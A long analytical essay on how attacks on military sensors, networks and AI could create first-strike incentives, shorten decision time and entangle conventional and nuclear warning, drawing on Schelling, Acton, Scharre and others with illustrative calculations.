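Schelling analysed the fear of being struck first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The paper opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this. Either may then shoot in self-defence.

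The political scientist Robert Jervis described a broader version of this problem in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which the steps a country takes to protect itself make other countries less safe. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) summarises the article's central claim that conditions that make attacking cheaper and more effective tend to make countries compete harder for security and go to war more often.

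The outbreak of the First World War fits this claim well. Europe's armies hurried to attack because they believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, even though trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defender a huge advantage. The navies, by contrast, prepared to defend themselves because they expected mines, submarines and coastal guns to defeat any attack on an enemy port.

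Fearon looked at a longer stretch of history and found decidedly mixed evidence that an advantage for the attacker causes war. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, question whether such an advantage always leaves states worse off. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when attacking is very difficult, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As attacking gets easier, their welfare falls but eventually partly recovers. Welfare here includes the cost of weapons, so the recovery does not mean that war becomes less likely.

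### How much fear is enough

A short calculation shows when fear alone could make an attack worthwhile. Suppose a government values peace at P, a war in which it strikes first at F, and a war in which its enemy strikes first at S. It prefers peace to any war, but would rather strike first than be struck first, so P > F > S. It believes the enemy will attack with probability *p*.

If the government strikes, it gets F. If it waits, it gets S with probability *p* and P with probability 1 − *p*, which averages

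(1 − p) × P + p × S.

Striking is better when F exceeds this average. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > (P − F) / (P − S).

The numerator, P − F, is what a side loses by attacking an enemy who would have kept the peace. The denominator adds F − S, which is what it loses by waiting when the enemy does attack. Schelling gives a more general version in a footnote, where a war can have a different value if both sides attack at once.

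| Illustrative case | P | F | S | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first is a moderate advantage | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Both armies depend on fragile systems | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Both armies can fight on without those systems | 100 | 55 | 50 | 0.90 |

In the moderate case, the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 67 per cent likely. That threshold falls to 22 per cent if both sides' systems are fragile, and rises to 90 per cent if both armies can fight on without their systems.

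Fragility lowers the threshold in two ways. If only the enemy's army is fragile, a first strike does it more damage, so F rises to 80 while S stays at 40, and the threshold falls from 67 to 33 per cent. If only the government's own army is fragile, S falls to 10 while F stays at 60, and the threshold falls to 44 per cent. A country's own dependence on AI can therefore give it more reason to strike first, even if its enemy uses none.

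In Schelling's analysis, each side's worry about the other's worry does not make war steadily more likely when both governments are calculating and know each other's position. Suppose that each will strike first if the other's chance of attacking exceeds 22 per cent, and that each has a 15 per cent chance of attacking for reasons unrelated to fear, such as ambition or a mistake. Both know that neither will strike out of fear, so each side's chance of attacking stays at 15 per cent. If one government's chance rises to 25 per cent, its rival decides to strike. The first government foresees this and decides to strike too, so war becomes certain. A small change near the threshold can matter more than a large change well below it.

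The risk of attack over a long crisis can cross the threshold even when the risk on each day is fairly low. If one side has a 3 per cent chance each day of attacking by mistake, the chance over ten days is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. In a turn-based version of Schelling's game, a player who faces such odds attacks on the first turn because they can already foresee the danger.

As Schelling recognised, people who act on nerves behave differently, and each side's fear can gradually increase the other's. Suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent chance of attacking, and every percentage point on one side's chance adds 0.6 of a point to the other's. Both chances climb to 25 per cent, since 10 + 0.6 × 25 = 25. This takes them from well below the 22 per cent threshold for fragile armies to above it.

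Schelling concluded from the model that a government can gain from making its enemy harder to surprise, because an enemy that feels safe has less reason to attack first. He compared the two countries to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

### What the threshold leaves out

The numbers are invented, and no government can measure the value of peace or war on such a scale. The formula also allows only two choices, but a real government can put its forces on alert, disperse them, negotiate or carry out a smaller attack. F has the same value whether or not the enemy was about to strike. The formula also gives no way to estimate *p*, which is hard to do when a screen goes blank and nobody knows why.

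The formula is most misleading if readers take the value of peace as fixed, because what a government expects from peace depends on the dispute. If it thinks waiting will lose it a territory it badly wants, P might be 85 instead of 100. With F at 80 and S at 10, a political change of this kind lowers the threshold from 22 to 7 per cent, so even a slight suspicion of attack is enough to favour striking first.

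The enemy's ability to retaliate matters just as much. If the enemy could still respond with nuclear weapons after being attacked, known as a second-strike capability, F may be barely better than S, and the threshold would then approach 100 per cent.

### Chinese plans to destroy an enemy's system

The formula shows when striking first could be an advantage, but governments may not reason this way. The fullest public evidence of how a major military would attack an enemy's sensing and command comes from China. Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, studied Chinese military publications for RAND and found that the PLA sees modern war as a contest between "operational systems", each combining command, firepower, information warfare, reconnaissance and support. In system destruction warfare, a force wins by paralysing the enemy's system, without having to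 annihilate its troops.

A Chinese textbook from 2012 lists what planners should attack:

- the flow of information through the enemy's system
- essential functions, such as command, reconnaissance and firepower
- the networks of physical sites that carry out those functions
- the timing of the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation

The last of these needs no destruction at all, since delaying a report can be enough.

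Some of this is official policy. China's 2015 defence white paper commits its forces to winning "system-vs-system operations" with information dominance and precision strikes. But the detailed lists of targets come from textbooks and articles, and Engstrom cautions that many of the capabilities they describe are aspirations.

System destruction warfare is a theory of how to win a war, not of who should start one. Parts of it favour speed. Schneider quotes a 2015 Chinese text on military strategy as saying that "whoever seizes the initiative in cyberspace will win the initiative in war". But Engstrom found that the PLA assembles most of an operational system only when a war seems near, and designs it for that war. This preparation would take time, and an enemy might notice it.

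Counter-AI warfare, which the exercise at Zhurihe illustrated, applies similar thinking to an opponent's software. In 2025 *PLA Daily* argued in a series of articles that the most reliable way to defeat military AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power together, according to Defense One. The attacks on algorithms include inputs crafted to make software search fruitlessly. The attacks on computing power combine physical and cyber strikes on data centres with large amounts of electromagnetic noise that tie up processors.

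Attacking sensing, command and computing together makes sense because an army can use one to repair another. For example, it can use fresh data and spare computing power to retrain a model that new camouflage has fooled. A combined attack prevents this, but it also gives the attacker a reason to strike everything at the outset, because attacking one part first would warn the enemy to protect the rest.

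Defense One calls these ideas a playbook, but it relies mainly on newspaper articles, researchers' studies and training exercises, which are weaker evidence than a published order or manual. Chinese officers also urge caution about their own military's AI. Lieutenant General He Lei, for example, argued in 2024 for strict limits on AI in war and keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands.

China is also becoming more exposed as its forces adopt more AI. RAND (2026) describes AI as central to "intelligentization", a priority of Xi Jinping meant to help China match or surpass the American military by mid-century. If China succeeds, it will have more to gain from disabling American systems and more to lose if the Americans disable its own.

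### American, NATO and Russian thinking

American forces routinely attack an enemy's sensors and command, and they know an enemy could do the same to them. The Pentagon's 2012 strategic guidance, which Schneider quotes, acknowledged that modern forces cannot fight effectively at high tempo without reliable networks and access to cyberspace and space.

Schneider (2018), in *The Information Revolution and International Stability*, finds that the preference for attack in American doctrine reinforces itself. Planners who favoured attack chose which digital technologies to buy, and those purchases then pushed the country further towards attack.

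American writing specifically about attacking AI comes mainly from individual authors, and the two articles described here are not official doctrine. *Time for a Counter-AI Strategy* (2020) appeared in a policy forum in a journal sponsored by the US Air Force. A 2026 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, describes an accelerating competition to "degrade and defeat adversary analytics", meaning the models an enemy uses to interpret its data.

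Kunertova's study of NATO is likewise a researcher's work, and much of its advice concerns how to withstand attacks.

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compares how Chinese and Russian writers expect AI to change military power. Their writing is good evidence of what officers and scholars are debating, but it cannot show what either general staff has ordered. Russia's practice is more informative than its theory, since its 2022 invasion began with attacks on Ukraine's communications.

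China, the United States and Russia all seem ready to attack an enemy's sensors and command early in a war. That is different from starting a war to attack them. In 1991 the United States and its allies had already decided to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and in 2022 Russia had already decided to invade Ukraine. The enemy's dependence on radars or modems affected how these wars opened, but there is little sign that it caused them.

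War plans can still narrow a government's choices in a crisis. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) recounts that the European powers of 1914 had planned for rapid mobilisation and attack, so once one mobilised, the others thought they had to follow. A president would face similar pressure if the generals had only one plan and said it would fail unless they struck first.

### Why governments rarely strike first

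Pre-emptive wars are rare. Betts cites a 1995 study by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967. Betts explains that starting a war is sure to harm the country that starts it, while its enemy might never attack. Governments can seldom tell whether an enemy is mobilising because it plans to attack or because it is afraid.

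Of the three, Betts considers only the Israeli attack clearly justified, and Israel's position was unusual. An Arab offensive could have split the country, so S was very low. Israel also had to call up its reservists to match its neighbours' numbers, and keeping them from their jobs for long risked economic collapse. Every week of waiting therefore reduced the value of peace. A country that fears for its networks can usually wait with less harm, though it may not think so if it believes an intruder is already inside them.

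Reiter's count is strong evidence against the idea that vulnerable armies regularly stumble into war, though one of the three wars in it killed millions of people. It is weaker evidence about a crisis between two great powers that both depend on AI, because no such crisis has happened yet. Schelling made a similar point about the Cold War, that surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show the game is safe.

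Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a page from a course on the causes of war, explains why the temptation to strike first usually doesn't lead to war. Because war is costly, two countries in a dispute can normally find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. Each expects to get 50 − 15 = 35 from fighting, so any division that gives each more than 35 is better for both.

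If striking first raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, each can expect 60 − 15 = 45 from a surprise attack. Both would still accept any division that gives each of them between 45 and 55. If striking first raises the chance to 70 per cent, each wants at least 55, and no division of 100 can give both that much. So a first-strike advantage makes peace impossible only if it is large compared with the cost of war. But even the smaller advantage shrinks the range of acceptable deals from 30 points to 10, so a misjudgement or a stubborn leader can more easily wreck the negotiations.

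Attackers also cannot be sure that the blow will work, because they cannot rehearse it on the enemy's real network and may not know about its backups. Suppose that for the fragile armies, a successful first strike is worth 80 and a failed one 20. If success and failure are equally likely, F drops to 50 and the threshold rises from 22 to 56 per cent. Recent wars give attackers good reason for doubt, since neither the Viasat attack nor Iran's strikes on radars stopped the other side from fighting.

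The effects of a successful attack may also wear off too soon. If jamming or a cyber attack disables an army's links for six hours, the attacker needs troops, ships or missiles ready to use those six hours. Assembling a large invasion force takes weeks and is hard to hide from satellites, so the enemy's generals may expect an invasion even if the attack on their networks is a surprise. Physical destruction lasts much longer, since an AN/TPY-2 radar takes years to replace. Destroying such radars with missiles also takes less preparation than an invasion.

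A country that strikes first may also lose allies and push neutral countries towards its enemy. International law probably adds little restraint, since Betts knows of no case in which it stopped a government from going to war when war seemed strategically necessary. If losing political support took 20 points off F for the fragile armies, the threshold would double to 44 per cent.

These drawbacks seem much smaller for an attack that kills nobody, such as the one on Viasat. Reiter's count would not include an operation that disabled a satellite but led to no fighting. A government might therefore jam or hack an enemy's systems in a crisis where it would never launch a missile. But an attack mild enough not to count as war probably won't disable an army for long, and the victim is likely to treat an attack that does cripple its army as the start of a war.

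The victim's reaction will also depend on the state of relations before the attack. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Healey and Jervis argue that cyber capabilities can ease tensions in some political conditions and worsen a crisis in others. A government that expects a dispute to end in talks may answer a hacked network with another hack, but one that expects an invasion may see the same intrusion as the start of it.

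## How such attacks shorten decision time

A government that loses a radar or a data link in a crisis may have only minutes to work out whether an attack has begun. Decision time is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is possible. In that time, someone has to receive the warning, find out what caused it (diagnosis), choose a response (deliberation) and send orders to the units that will carry it out (transmission). Deliberation usually loses the most time, because leaders have only what is left over from the other steps.

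### Where the minutes go

Suppose a cruise missile will hit an air base 15 minutes after launch. The commander can save the aircraft by sending them up, but the enemy might mistake a mass take-off for the start of an attack. A distant radar detects the missile after 2 minutes, officers take 3 minutes to confirm that it is real, and it takes another 4 to send the order and get the aircraft into the air. The commander therefore has 6 minutes to decide. The table shows how this time changes if the enemy has already attacked part of the base's network.

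| Situation | Minutes until warning | Diagnosis | Orders and take-off | Left for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attack | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Blinding: only a short-range radar still works | 8 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Paralysing: officers check the data by hand | 2 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Deafening: orders take a slower route | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

If the enemy has both paralysed and deafened the base, the steps other than the commander's decision take 17 minutes, so the missile lands before they are complete even if the commander decides instantly. An opponent can also cut deliberation time directly, by attacking so often that leaders face a new event before they have dealt with the last one.

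The commander could save time by ordering take-off before anyone has confirmed that the missile is real, or by authorising pilots in advance to leave without an order. Both shortcuts make it more likely that the base will react to a false alarm. This matters little if the aircraft can land again, but the commander cannot recall missiles fired in response.

In this example, leaders face a real missile and a known deadline. When a screen goes blank, they may not know whether anything is coming, so finding out why it went blank matters most.

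### What a silent sensor means

A sensor can go silent because an enemy attacked it, a part failed or a storm interfered. Finding the cause can take a long time even when nobody is trying to deceive the investigators. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of Apollo 13. The astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt when an oxygen tank exploded, but they and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source of their strange instrument readings. An officer hundreds of kilometres from a silent radar has less evidence of what went wrong.

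Suppose that an attack would silence a sensor with probability 0.9, while a fault or bad weather does so with probability 0.02 over the same period. A government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an attack is under way, and then the sensor goes silent. The probability of an attack rises to

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 31 per cent.

If the government already put the chance at 10 per cent because of a crisis, the same outage raises it to 83 per cent. In both cases the outage multiplies the odds of an attack by 45, which is 0.9 divided by 0.02. The results differ only because the government's initial estimate was higher in the crisis.

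The same outage is therefore safer in peacetime. Even 1 per cent is a high estimate of the chance of an attack on an ordinary day. If the government starts at 1 in 10,000, the outage raises the probability to less than half a per cent, and technicians can treat it as a repair job. They can also spend all afternoon on it, because nobody expects missiles within the hour. In a crisis, leaders are more suspicious and have less time to check.

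A figure of 83 per cent is far above the 22 per cent at which striking first became worthwhile for the two fragile armies in the earlier example. However, an enemy may jam a sensor to hide a ship or send a message without planning a war, so a major attack is less likely than interference with the sensor.

More time for diagnosis can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to inspect the sensor. If a fault caused the outage, the engineer has an 80 per cent chance of finding it. If an attack caused it, the engineer still has a 5 per cent chance of finding an unrelated fault. In the crisis, finding a fault lowers the probability of an attack from 83 to 24 per cent, and finding none raises it to 96 per cent. Leaders who must decide within 10 minutes have to act on the 83 per cent estimate, because the inspection will not be finished.

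How much a second silent sensor strengthens the evidence of an attack depends on whether one fault can disable both sensors. If faults are independent, two outages raise a 1 per cent suspicion of attack to 95 per cent. If a fault that silences one sensor has a 50 per cent chance of silencing the other, for example because they share a power supply, two outages raise the suspicion only to 45 per cent. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event, which may be harmless in intent, disables several systems. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the external power and the resulting tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators. Officers therefore need to know in advance which sensors can fail together.

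Harmless outages may also become more common in a crisis, when units move their equipment and use it more heavily. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist. The likely cause was electromagnetic interference, possibly because troops had arranged their radars unusually. If the chance of a harmless outage rises from 2 to 10 per cent in a crisis, an outage raises suspicion of an attack to 50 per cent instead of 83. Ukrainian drone crews who lose satellite navigation every day learn little from losing it again. This familiarity prevents overreaction, but it also lets an attacker hide a serious attack among routine jamming.

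### People under pressure

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, is the best-known example of a person diagnosing a false alarm under pressure. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Soviet rules required the duty officer to report an attack, but Petrov reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

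Scharre described Petrov's reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Petrov knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. An attack with only five missiles made no sense, since the United States would presumably have launched far more. Ground radar operators also saw nothing. Still, Petrov later put the chance that the warning was real at about 50%.

If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have dismissed it too, or they might have launched on warning, before the missiles could arrive. The case shows how much a good diagnosis can depend on a second sensor. If someone had already blinded the ground radars, Petrov could have learned nothing from their failure to detect missiles. Asking the Americans over the hotline would not have helped much either because, as CNAS points out, the United States would have denied an attack whether or not it had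 launched one.

On 24 March 2003 a Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The system that should have identified the jet as friendly failed. An operator had to approve the shot and did, killing the jet's crew. An internal US Army investigation criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question". In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

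These cases show that people can trust a machine too much or too little, but not how often they do either. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In some rounds, their first answer was final. In the others, they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

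People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after seeing its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with some background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Participants also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Pressure may make people rely more on machines, but the effect is small and the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right.

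In the newer study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They looked at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it an estimated 18 per cent of the time and the cadets 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of all trials. But that figure seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

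The results suggest that officers with suitable training may be less prone to automation bias than many critics fear, although the study could not show that training caused the difference. The conditions were also easier than in a war. Participants identified the aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven sees the software's label first. No lives depended on the answer, and the wrong advice was random, while an enemy would try to make false advice convincing.

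The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in peacetime, but in a war an enemy may have corrupted the software since its last test. Officers who trust it because of that test would then be relying on outdated information.

### Flash wars and the flash crash

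Scharre worries that war could eventually become too fast for people to diagnose anything. Air defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can respond. If one army gains an advantage by automating more of its decisions, its rivals may feel forced to follow, even if the machines' decisions are worse. Neither side can test its software against the other's, because the other's is secret. Scharre fears that the two systems could interact in ways nobody planned and escalate the conflict before anyone could stop them, which he calls a flash war.

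Attacks on communication links add to this pressure, since jamming gives armies a reason to let weapons act without human approval. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, "war"* that automated defence could effectively start a war, for example through an encounter between underwater drones or an automatic response to a cyber attack.

Suppose two automated systems take turns responding to each other, and each response takes 10 seconds. If a leader needs 10 minutes to understand the situation, 60 responses will have occurred by then. If each is 10 per cent stronger than the one before, the last is about 300 times as strong as the original provocation. The exchange will have almost died out if each is 10 per cent weaker. Speed therefore turns a small incident into a large one only if the systems tend to respond more strongly each time, which depends on the instructions people gave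 them.

Scharre models this on the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Between 2.32 and 2.45 that afternoon, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other trading programs reacted to the sales and to one another. The Dow Jones, another share index, lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes, Defense One (2015) reports.

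At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover. CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC-SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME ran the exchange and had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports the claim. Because the original program went on selling until 2.51, the pause seems to have worked by interrupting the reactions to that selling.

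Battlefields have nothing like the circuit breakers that halt trading when market prices move too quickly, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way an exchange can cancel a trade made at an absurd price. Markets also have regulators with power over all the traders. Staff from two American agencies published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash of May 6, 2010, and a full report that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Exchanges introduced circuit breakers for individual shares after the crash, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. In a war, no authority could inspect both sides' software or order them to stop, as Johnson points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*.

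These differences make a flash war harder to stop than a flash crash, but others make it less likely to begin. A program can sell shares in a fraction of a second and keep selling until it has none left, whereas a missile takes minutes or hours to arrive and an army soon has to reload. The analogy fits cyber attacks and jamming best, because machines on both sides can respond immediately. Ukraine first struck a Yandex data centre 15 days after Russia began attacking data centres in Kyiv, so leaders had time to choose each step in that exchange.

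In *Hyperwar*, an extract from a book on military AI, Scharre discusses a Chinese officer's prediction of a "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for the human brain. He considers it unlikely in the near or medium term. The nearer danger is that people keep their formal role but have too little time to carry it out.

### Chinese worries about losing control

Many Chinese defence experts share this concern. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Most of the writers worked for the PLA or the defence industry, and the vast majority worried that speeding up operations and handing decisions to machines could make a conflict escalate out of control. Scholars from the PLA Air Force wrote that AI would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Others feared that competition would push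 governments to deploy systems before testing them properly, or that automated cyber defences would escalate an exchange of hacking.

Bresnick notes that these views conflict with established Chinese military theory, which holds that a government can control escalation and even benefit from it. The articles are not official guidance, and Bresnick found no sign that China would soon change its approach to crises.

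Bresnick's choice of articles may also exaggerate the worry. For the earlier study *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 articles published between 2020 and 2022, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. If the later review drew mainly on those 59, as seems likely, it left out many authors who saw fewer problems. But Chinese authors can suffer professionally for criticising their own military, so some may have withheld their doubts.

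Many of the papers also welcome AI that finds targets and reaches decisions faster. An officer can believe that speed makes crises dangerous and still want to be faster than the enemy, and Scharre expects the competition to work this way.

China's behaviour in past crises suggests that governments could also lose time because one side refuses to talk. According to Bresnick, Chinese officials cut off military contacts after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. The following year they did not answer calls from the US defence secretary after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. A denial by telephone proves little, as Petrov's case shows, but a call can still help if an accident has left evidence that the other side can check. If nobody answers, each government has to work out what happened on its own.

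### A slower and more confused war

Other scholars doubt that AI will make wars faster at all. Drawing on the economics of AI, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) describe machine learning in *Prediction and Judgment* as a cheap way to make predictions, by which they mean filling in missing information. But a decision also requires data to base the prediction on and judgement about what matters. Software may predict rain, but a person still has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

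As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable. Companies can often get both because they work in fairly stable conditions with common standards. In war, conditions change violently, leaders disagree about their aims, and the enemy has strong reason to attack the data. In *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* (The National Interest), Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that using AI in war will lead to "more delays and confusion" rather than faster and more decisive operations. They wrote this early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and thought AI was helping to prolong the war by strengthening Ukraine's defence.

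An army might well fight quickly until its enemy starts to interfere with its data, and slowly after that. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but they had probably prepared many of those targets in advance, and Iran did little to corrupt the data behind the strikes, as far as is known. The speed of those strikes therefore may not show how fast an army can fight when its data is under attack.

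A slower war may not give leaders more time, however. If false data doubles the time that officers at the air base need to confirm a missile, the missile still arrives after 15 minutes, and the commander has 3 minutes to decide instead of 6. Confusion gives leaders more time only if it delays the enemy too. Goldfarb and Lindsay may therefore be right about the pace of war even if the side under attack has less time to decide.

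A force that has lost its sensors may also pause. It cannot fire at a mobile launcher it cannot find, and a sensible commander will not send aircraft into airspace that nobody is watching. Johnson adds that uncertainty about what an enemy's AI can do might make a government more cautious. This is a good reason to doubt that blinding a force automatically leads to escalation. But a blinded force can still hit airfields, ports and data centres, because it already knows where they are. If its leaders fear losing their missiles next, they may fire them at those targets while they can.

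AI could also speed up diagnosis. Within seconds, software can compare an outage with thousands of earlier faults, check the weather and look for similar failures elsewhere. Scharre worries about flash wars but accepts that automation might give leaders more time and better information about a nuclear warning. If software at the air base confirmed the missile in 1 minute instead of 3, the commander would have 8 minutes to decide.

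This benefit depends on good data, which an enemy may already have corrupted. The Soviet computer program VRYAN was meant to warn of an American nuclear attack. According to Johnson, its data was often biased, and its results increased the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. In terms of the outage calculation, such a program can raise a government's suspicion from 1 to 10 per cent before any sensor fails.

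Diagnosing an attack faster helps only if leaders use the extra minutes to think. An army may instead strike back sooner, leaving its enemy less time to explain an accident.

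## When the same sensors and links serve nuclear forces

Some of the satellites, radars and links that help an army fight a conventional war also warn of nuclear attack or carry orders to nuclear forces. Strategists call this sharing entanglement. An opponent who disables a shared warning satellite to win a conventional battle also weakens its owner's ability to detect a nuclear attack, and the owner may have only minutes to judge what the attacker intended. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, uses the word more broadly to include missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones.

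### What nuclear command does

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the equipment, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, consult their advisers and send orders to nuclear forces. According to Shanahan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US air force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, writes that leaders might have days or weeks to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but might have only minutes if they plan to launch on warning.

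A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. An infrared satellite can detect its exhaust within a minute or so of launch, but a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact. A government that loses its warning satellites therefore loses about half its warning time. It also loses the chance to check one kind of sensor against another, as Petrov did in 1983.

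American warning satellites had only a nuclear role until the mid-1980s, according to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. They now also alert defences against conventional ballistic missiles. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, calculated that once older equipment was retired, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup. In 2014 the general in charge of US Space Command said that losing a single warning satellite could end continuous coverage of all possible launch areas. The United States has since begun to launch missile-tracking satellites in larger numbers, so the system is probably less fragile now.

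Ground radars are less entangled, because most of them watch for missiles launched from much further away than today's conventional weapons can fly. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, thought that only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to matter much in defending against conventional missiles. Longer-range conventional missiles would give more radars a role in conventional defence. Hypersonic gliders, which fly too low for these radars to see well, would give satellites that role too. If the United States fields conventional gliders, Russia's warning satellites may become the best means of detecting them, and American planners will have a new reason to attack those satellites.

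### How a conventional attack could cause a nuclear alarm

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the best-known argument about entanglement in a 2018 journal article. Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and American interceptors are stopping most of China's missiles. China disables an American warning satellite so that more of its missiles get through. Acton calls this an incidental attack, because its purpose is conventional and the damage to nuclear warning is a side effect.

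American officials see only that someone has disabled part of their nuclear warning system in the middle of a war. They may conclude that China is planning a nuclear strike, because a country planning one would probably begin the same way. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It can cause escalation even if the officials are sure their nuclear forces would survive.

The officials may also worry about losing the means to limit the damage from a nuclear strike. Missile defences and attacks on an enemy's launchers need some of the same satellites. If China seems likely to disable more of them, American commanders may want to attack Chinese nuclear launchers while they still can, even if they think a Chinese nuclear strike is fairly unlikely. A country with a smaller or more exposed arsenal has the simpler fear that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them.

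Sharing a satellite makes an attack on it more likely, but also gives the attack a less alarming explanation. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, and that such an enemy would attack the warning satellites with probability 0.9. If the satellites have no conventional use, an enemy fighting only a conventional war might attack them 1 per cent of the time. An attack would then raise the probability that a nuclear strike is coming to

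0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 65 per cent.

If the satellites also help to shoot down conventional missiles, the enemy might attack them 40 per cent of the time for that reason alone. The same calculation then gives only 4 per cent. In the worst case, the enemy attacks the satellites for their conventional use and the owner's nuclear officers forget about that use, so they believe the figure is 65 per cent when it is really 4 per cent.

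Even officers who remember this would still have lost the satellites, so they would have fewer ways to check whether a second alarm was false.

Acton thinks the danger is growing because conventional and cyber weapons are improving, NC3 relies more on shared equipment, and the American system has fewer backups than during the Cold War. China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack an enemy's command and sensing early in a conventional war. AI adds to the danger because a force whose targeting software depends on a satellite's data gives its enemy one more reason to attack that satellite.

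Hackers can cause similar confusion without disabling anything. In a separate article on cyber weapons, Acton warns that a victim might mistake spying for an attack or blame its opponent for a third country's operation, and that malware might spread by accident from conventional networks to nuclear ones.

False data could also reach nuclear decisions through AI in systems outside NC3. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear power intends to build AI directly into its NC3, but considers it almost certain that AI will enter the intelligence and conventional systems around it. Leaders may then not know that AI shaped the information they receive. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, warns that an enemy who compromises AI-enabled surveillance could create a false impression of an imminent threat. A decoy meant to make an army waste shells might be reported as real in a briefing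 about nuclear options, although there is no public record of this happening.

### Conventional campaigns against nuclear powers

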